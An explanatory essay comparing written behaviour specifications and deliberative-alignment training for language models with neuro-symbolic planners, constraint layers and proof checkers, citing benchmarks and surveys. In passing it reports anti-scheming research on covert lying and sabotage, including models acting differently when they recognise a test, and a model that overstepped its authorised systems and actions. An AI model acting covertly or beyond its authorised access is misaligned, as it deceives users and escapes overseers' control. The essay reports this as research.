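OpenAI has published the *Model Spec*, its description of how its models should behave, since 2024. It ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override those of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions override users'. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Most of it explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. A short list of "hard constraints" forbids actions such as helping someone make biological weapons. Companies also shape behaviour with example answers and rewards for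 good ones, but only the documents state the intended behaviour in a form people can read.

The best argument for this approach is that a network can interpret words that nobody can define in logic. Suppose a driving rule reads "stop at red lights unless a police officer waves you through or stopping would put someone in danger". A logical version needs predicates for the gesture and for danger, and a classifier for each. An LLM has learned how people use the word "danger" from a huge amount of text, so it may apply the exception to a case the designer never considered, such as a lorry with failed brakes coming up behind. A logical rule with no predicate for that lorry would make the car stop. Many important terms in the two companies' documents, such as "honest" and "harmful", are equally hard to define.

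A formal rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano give the example of a bank that forbids its lending model to use ZIP codes, to avoid discriminating against neighbourhoods. The model can work out the ZIP code from property values and local businesses, so it can obey the rule and still discriminate. The rule "Do not disadvantage people because of where they live" would cover this case, but somebody would then have to judge which differences between applicants are justified.

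*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trains models to apply a written policy:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the best ones.
3. They train the first model on this reasoning and these answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy itself.
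4. In a further round of training, the grader rewards answers that comply.

These steps do not rule out violations, and neither does training on Anthropic's hard constraints, which can only make violations rare. A hard rule in a Markov logic network, by contrast, gives every violation probability zero.

### How well do models follow written instructions?

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Language models did the grading, so some apparent violations may be grading mistakes.

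Training aimed at one narrow problem can do much better. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes teaching models a short policy against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly sabotaging a task. In tests designed to provoke such actions, the training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may come from the model recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers found made covert actions rarer. Even a true rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one covert action over 100 independent opportunities.

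Specifications written in ordinary language also contain conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on situations in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as assuming good intent and refusing dangerous requests. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of these situations. OpenAI's models broke the *Model Spec* 5 to 13 times as often in situations with strong disagreement as in the others. Comparing models is therefore a rough substitute for the consistency check that a logic solver performs on formal rules. It works on ordinary text, but it finds conflicts only in the situations tested.

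More capable models still have this problem. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the systems and actions it was authorised to use. Ordinary software can enforce part of such a limit, for instance by refusing connections to computers that are not on an approved list, as the guards around language models do.

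A constraint layer does better than any of these figures on rules that a designer can formalise. Every path that Casper produced was valid, even with a network that produced valid paths only 6% of the time on its own. But Casper has no variable for deception, so nobody can give it the rule "do not deceive the user". The two approaches therefore mostly cover different rules, and a fair comparison needs a task that both can handle.

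### A robot planner against a neural robot model

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *The Price Is Not Right*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of blocks to another place, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The neural system was π0, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot arm movements. They fine-tuned it for the puzzle. Their neuro-symbolic system used a planner to choose the moves and a small neural network to carry them out. Both systems controlled a simulated robot.

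| | Neuro-symbolic system | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks, as in training | 95% solved | 34% solved |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% solved | 0% solved |
| Training time | 34 minutes | more than a day and a half |
| Energy used in training | about 1% of the VLA's | 100% |

The training times come from Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. The researchers work at Tufts.

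The two sides did not receive the same knowledge. The VLA had its general training on robot data and the fine-tuning examples, but no explicit rules. The planner had a description of the puzzle in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that lists what each action requires and what it changes. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, a related paper from 2025, shows how short such a description can be. In simplified form, its only action for this puzzle is:

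```
MOVE block from A to B
  requires: block is on A, nothing is on block,
            nothing is on B, B is larger than block
  result:   block is on B, A is free, B is not free
```

This contains the complete logic of the puzzle, whether an engineer writes it or a program infers it from labelled demonstrations. The planner can't propose an illegal move, and it can solve the puzzle with four blocks as reliably as with three. The 22% of failures with four blocks therefore probably came from recognising or handling the blocks.

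The VLA's failures suggest that it had not learned the general method. Errors in carrying out individual moves seem to explain them less well. Three blocks need at least seven moves, so the VLA's 34% success rate corresponds to about 86% per move if errors are independent. Four blocks need at least 15 moves, so at 86% per move the VLA would still have solved the puzzle about 10% of the time, but it never did.

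The Tower of Hanoi is nearly ideal for a planner because its rules are few, exact and complete. The result shows how much a correct description of a task helps, but not how often designers can supply one. For a home robot, the description would also have to cover what happens when the robot pulls a tablecloth or picks up a wet glass.

Better training can also close much of the gap on other tasks. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), a reinforcement learning method raised a VLA's success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of multi-step household tasks, from 17.3% to 97.6%. The trained model receives only text and images, but its training signal uses physical relations between objects, so it may have had some structured help while it learned. These tasks also need far fewer steps than a four-block puzzle, and a robot can learn each one without discovering a general rule.

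#### Adding a planner to the same network

Testing the same network with and without a planner is a cleaner way to measure the planner's value. *SkipVLA* (2026) does this on a real robot with two VLAs, each fine-tuned on 50 human demonstrations per task. A classical planner takes over some of the steps, so the robot runs the VLA less often. On three pick-and-place tasks with 20 trials each, the planner cut the energy used by the robot's computer by 52.4% for one VLA and 29.1% for the other, and improved the success rates. The energy figures cover only successful trials and exclude the motors, but both versions used the same network and demonstrations, so the planner probably caused the difference.

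*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to longer household tasks in simulation. A model that understands images explores the home and builds a symbolic description of it, and a search program then looks for a plan under PDDL rules. With models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the system did substantially better than larger models that chose their actions directly, and it generated less text. Here too, the symbolic side started with more knowledge, because it was given the conditions and effects of every household action.

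### Data and computing cost

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) claims that built-in knowledge can greatly reduce the data a system needs. The evidence supports this for tasks with a known structure. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, a well-known system for answering questions about images, performed strongly with only 10% of the training data, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025), a survey of research from 2017 to 2024.

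The advantage usually shrinks as data becomes plentiful. DeepProbLog's lead over an ordinary network at adding digits fell from 44 percentage points with 300 training pairs to less than 4 with 30,000. In a case described by Delvecchio and colleagues, a network trained with probabilistic soft logic, a language of weighted rules, was good at finding the structure of conversations when labels were scarce, but a simpler network without the rules overtook it as labels were added. Networks can also avoid the need for labels by learning from unlabelled text. In fact-checking, a neural system that did this beat a neuro-symbolic one that depended on a small labelled set.

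The amount of computation needed varies even more. A planner for the Tower of Hanoi needs very little, whereas DeepProbLog could not finish training on sums of four-digit numbers. The 1% figure for energy covers only the training for this one puzzle. It omits the VLA's original training, which would add to the VLA's energy use but serves many tasks. It also omits the engineers' time, which can be the largest cost of a symbolic system.

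### Changing a rule and explaining a decision

Anyone who can write can edit written instructions. If the model reads the instructions with every request, the new version applies at once, and it can use concepts for which nobody has built a classifier. If the model learned the instructions in training, as in deliberative alignment, the developer must retrain it. In both cases, only testing can show whether the edit worked and whether it changed any other behaviour.

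Editing a formal rule has a predictable effect. In ProbLog, one extra line exempted ambulances from the red-light rule without changing the network. Preparing such a change can still take time, since Casper took 16 minutes to process its rules for a large map. The edit also works as intended only if the symbol "red" corresponds to an actual red light.

Symbolic systems also give more exact explanations. A planner can list the conditions that made a move legal, and a program can check that list. An LLM can explain its answer in fluent text, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, therefore accepts an explanation as evidence only if it has a formal structure that a program can run or check.

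However, exact explanations do not always help people. Stan and colleagues describe an experiment with 3,800 participants in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A reasoning shortcut can also make an exact explanation false.

### Breadth of tasks

Purely neural systems have a clear advantage in breadth. A single LLM can translate, write code and answer medical questions, while most neuro-symbolic systems need new symbols and rules for each kind of task. They also tend to score lower on tasks with varied, real-world data. Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven neuro-symbolic methods with neural competitors:

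| Task | Neuro-symbolic method | Its score | Difference from the neural competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding relations in documents | JMLR | 77.9% accuracy | +10.8 |
| Reasoning about time in dialogues | LECTER | 71.5% accuracy | +6.5 |
| Detecting false posts with images | NSLM | 84.4% F1 | −3.7 |
| Holding a goal-oriented dialogue | NS-Dial | 10.6 BLEU | −9.4 |
| Common sense about time | SLEER | 69.0% F1 | −10.5 |
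| Answering questions about 3D scenes | NS3D | 67.0% accuracy | −10.5 |
| Checking factual claims | QA-NatVer | 70.3% accuracy | −20.0 |

BLEU measures how closely a text matches a reference text. The second row overstates the neuro-symbolic method's advantage, because LECTER got credit if either of its two best answers was right, while GPT-3.5 had only one attempt. That leaves one clear neuro-symbolic win in the seven comparisons.

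The systems also differ in size and training data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the symbols. In the third row, for example, the neural competitor probably won because it used a more advanced image model. All of the scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether a system obeyed a rule.

### Do networks need symbols to reason?

Results from 2026 make it hard to defend the claim that networks without symbols cannot do some kinds of reasoning. Critics of deep learning have long made this claim, and Delvecchio and colleagues still describe the way networks represent information as a "physical barrier to hierarchical and abstract planning".

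ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When it appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Progress in mathematics was similar. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version.

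These scores do not prove that a network can do everything without symbols. Modern models can often write and run programs, and Chiatti and colleagues count a network that calls a Python interpreter as using explicit symbolic reasoning. A network may also develop something like symbols internally. But nobody gave Astra the rules of each game, which refutes the claim that a designer has to supply the symbols.

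A weaker claim, that networks reason unreliably, has better support. Mättas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which language models did worse on school mathematics problems after small changes that left the logic the same. Those studies tested older models, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the Tower of Hanoi experiment as further support. But π0 is a model for controlling robots, so its failure is weak evidence of whether a leading LLM could work out the moves. The experiment better supports Marcus's more modest conclusion that different jobs need different tools.

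Reasoning ability also does not guarantee compliance, since a system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game may still break a rule it understands. OpenAI shelved Astra's successor in the same month that Astra achieved these scores.

### Proof checkers

Some of the strongest AI results in mathematics come from combining a neural network with a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The checker rejects invalid steps, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed.

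Supporters of both neuro-symbolic and purely neural methods claim systems like AlphaProof, in which a neural network finds proofs and a symbolic checker verifies them. Chiatti and colleagues, most of whom work on neuro-symbolic AI, list AlphaProof as an example of their approach because the checker ensures that the result is correct. Supporters of neural methods can reply that the network does the difficult part, finding the proof, and that leading models now solve many problems without a checker. Both descriptions are accurate, but AlphaProof fits even the strict definition of neuro-symbolic AI because the network and the checker jointly determine which proofs it returns.

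The checker matters most when nobody has time to read the output. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. When a result has a formal proof, a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning.

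Guaranteed Safe AI would extend this arrangement from mathematics to systems that act in the world, where it is harder to apply. A car's checker depends on what the camera has recognised, whereas a mathematical statement contains everything needed to check its proof. The car also needs a safe alternative immediately if the checker rejects its planned action as it approaches a junction, while rejecting a bad proof only causes a delay.

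### How often do researchers measure compliance?

The main advantage these methods promise is obedience to explicit rules, but the surveys suggest that researchers measure other things more often. Mättas and colleagues classified the evidence in 152 papers by the goal it supports, and one paper can account for several entries in their tables. The tables contain 127 entries with measured evidence of better performance, such as accuracy or speed, but only 54 with measured evidence of greater reliability. Another 29 entries on reliability rely on a proof or a formally checked property, and 8 rely only on the researchers' assertion. "Reliability" also includes resistance to unusual inputs, so the number of entries that measure compliance with rules must be below 54.

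For reliability, the limitation that Mättas and colleagues recorded most often (51 times) was that the guarantee covered only a particular property or held only under particular assumptions.

Another problem, Delvecchio and colleagues found, is that researchers often evaluate a new method on artificial tasks designed around its strengths. They excluded such tasks from their own comparison. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and found that evaluation methods vary widely and that few studies involve human participants. They recommend always reporting how often a system satisfies its constraints alongside its accuracy. When rules are added during training, they recommend measuring violations on test data as well as training data.
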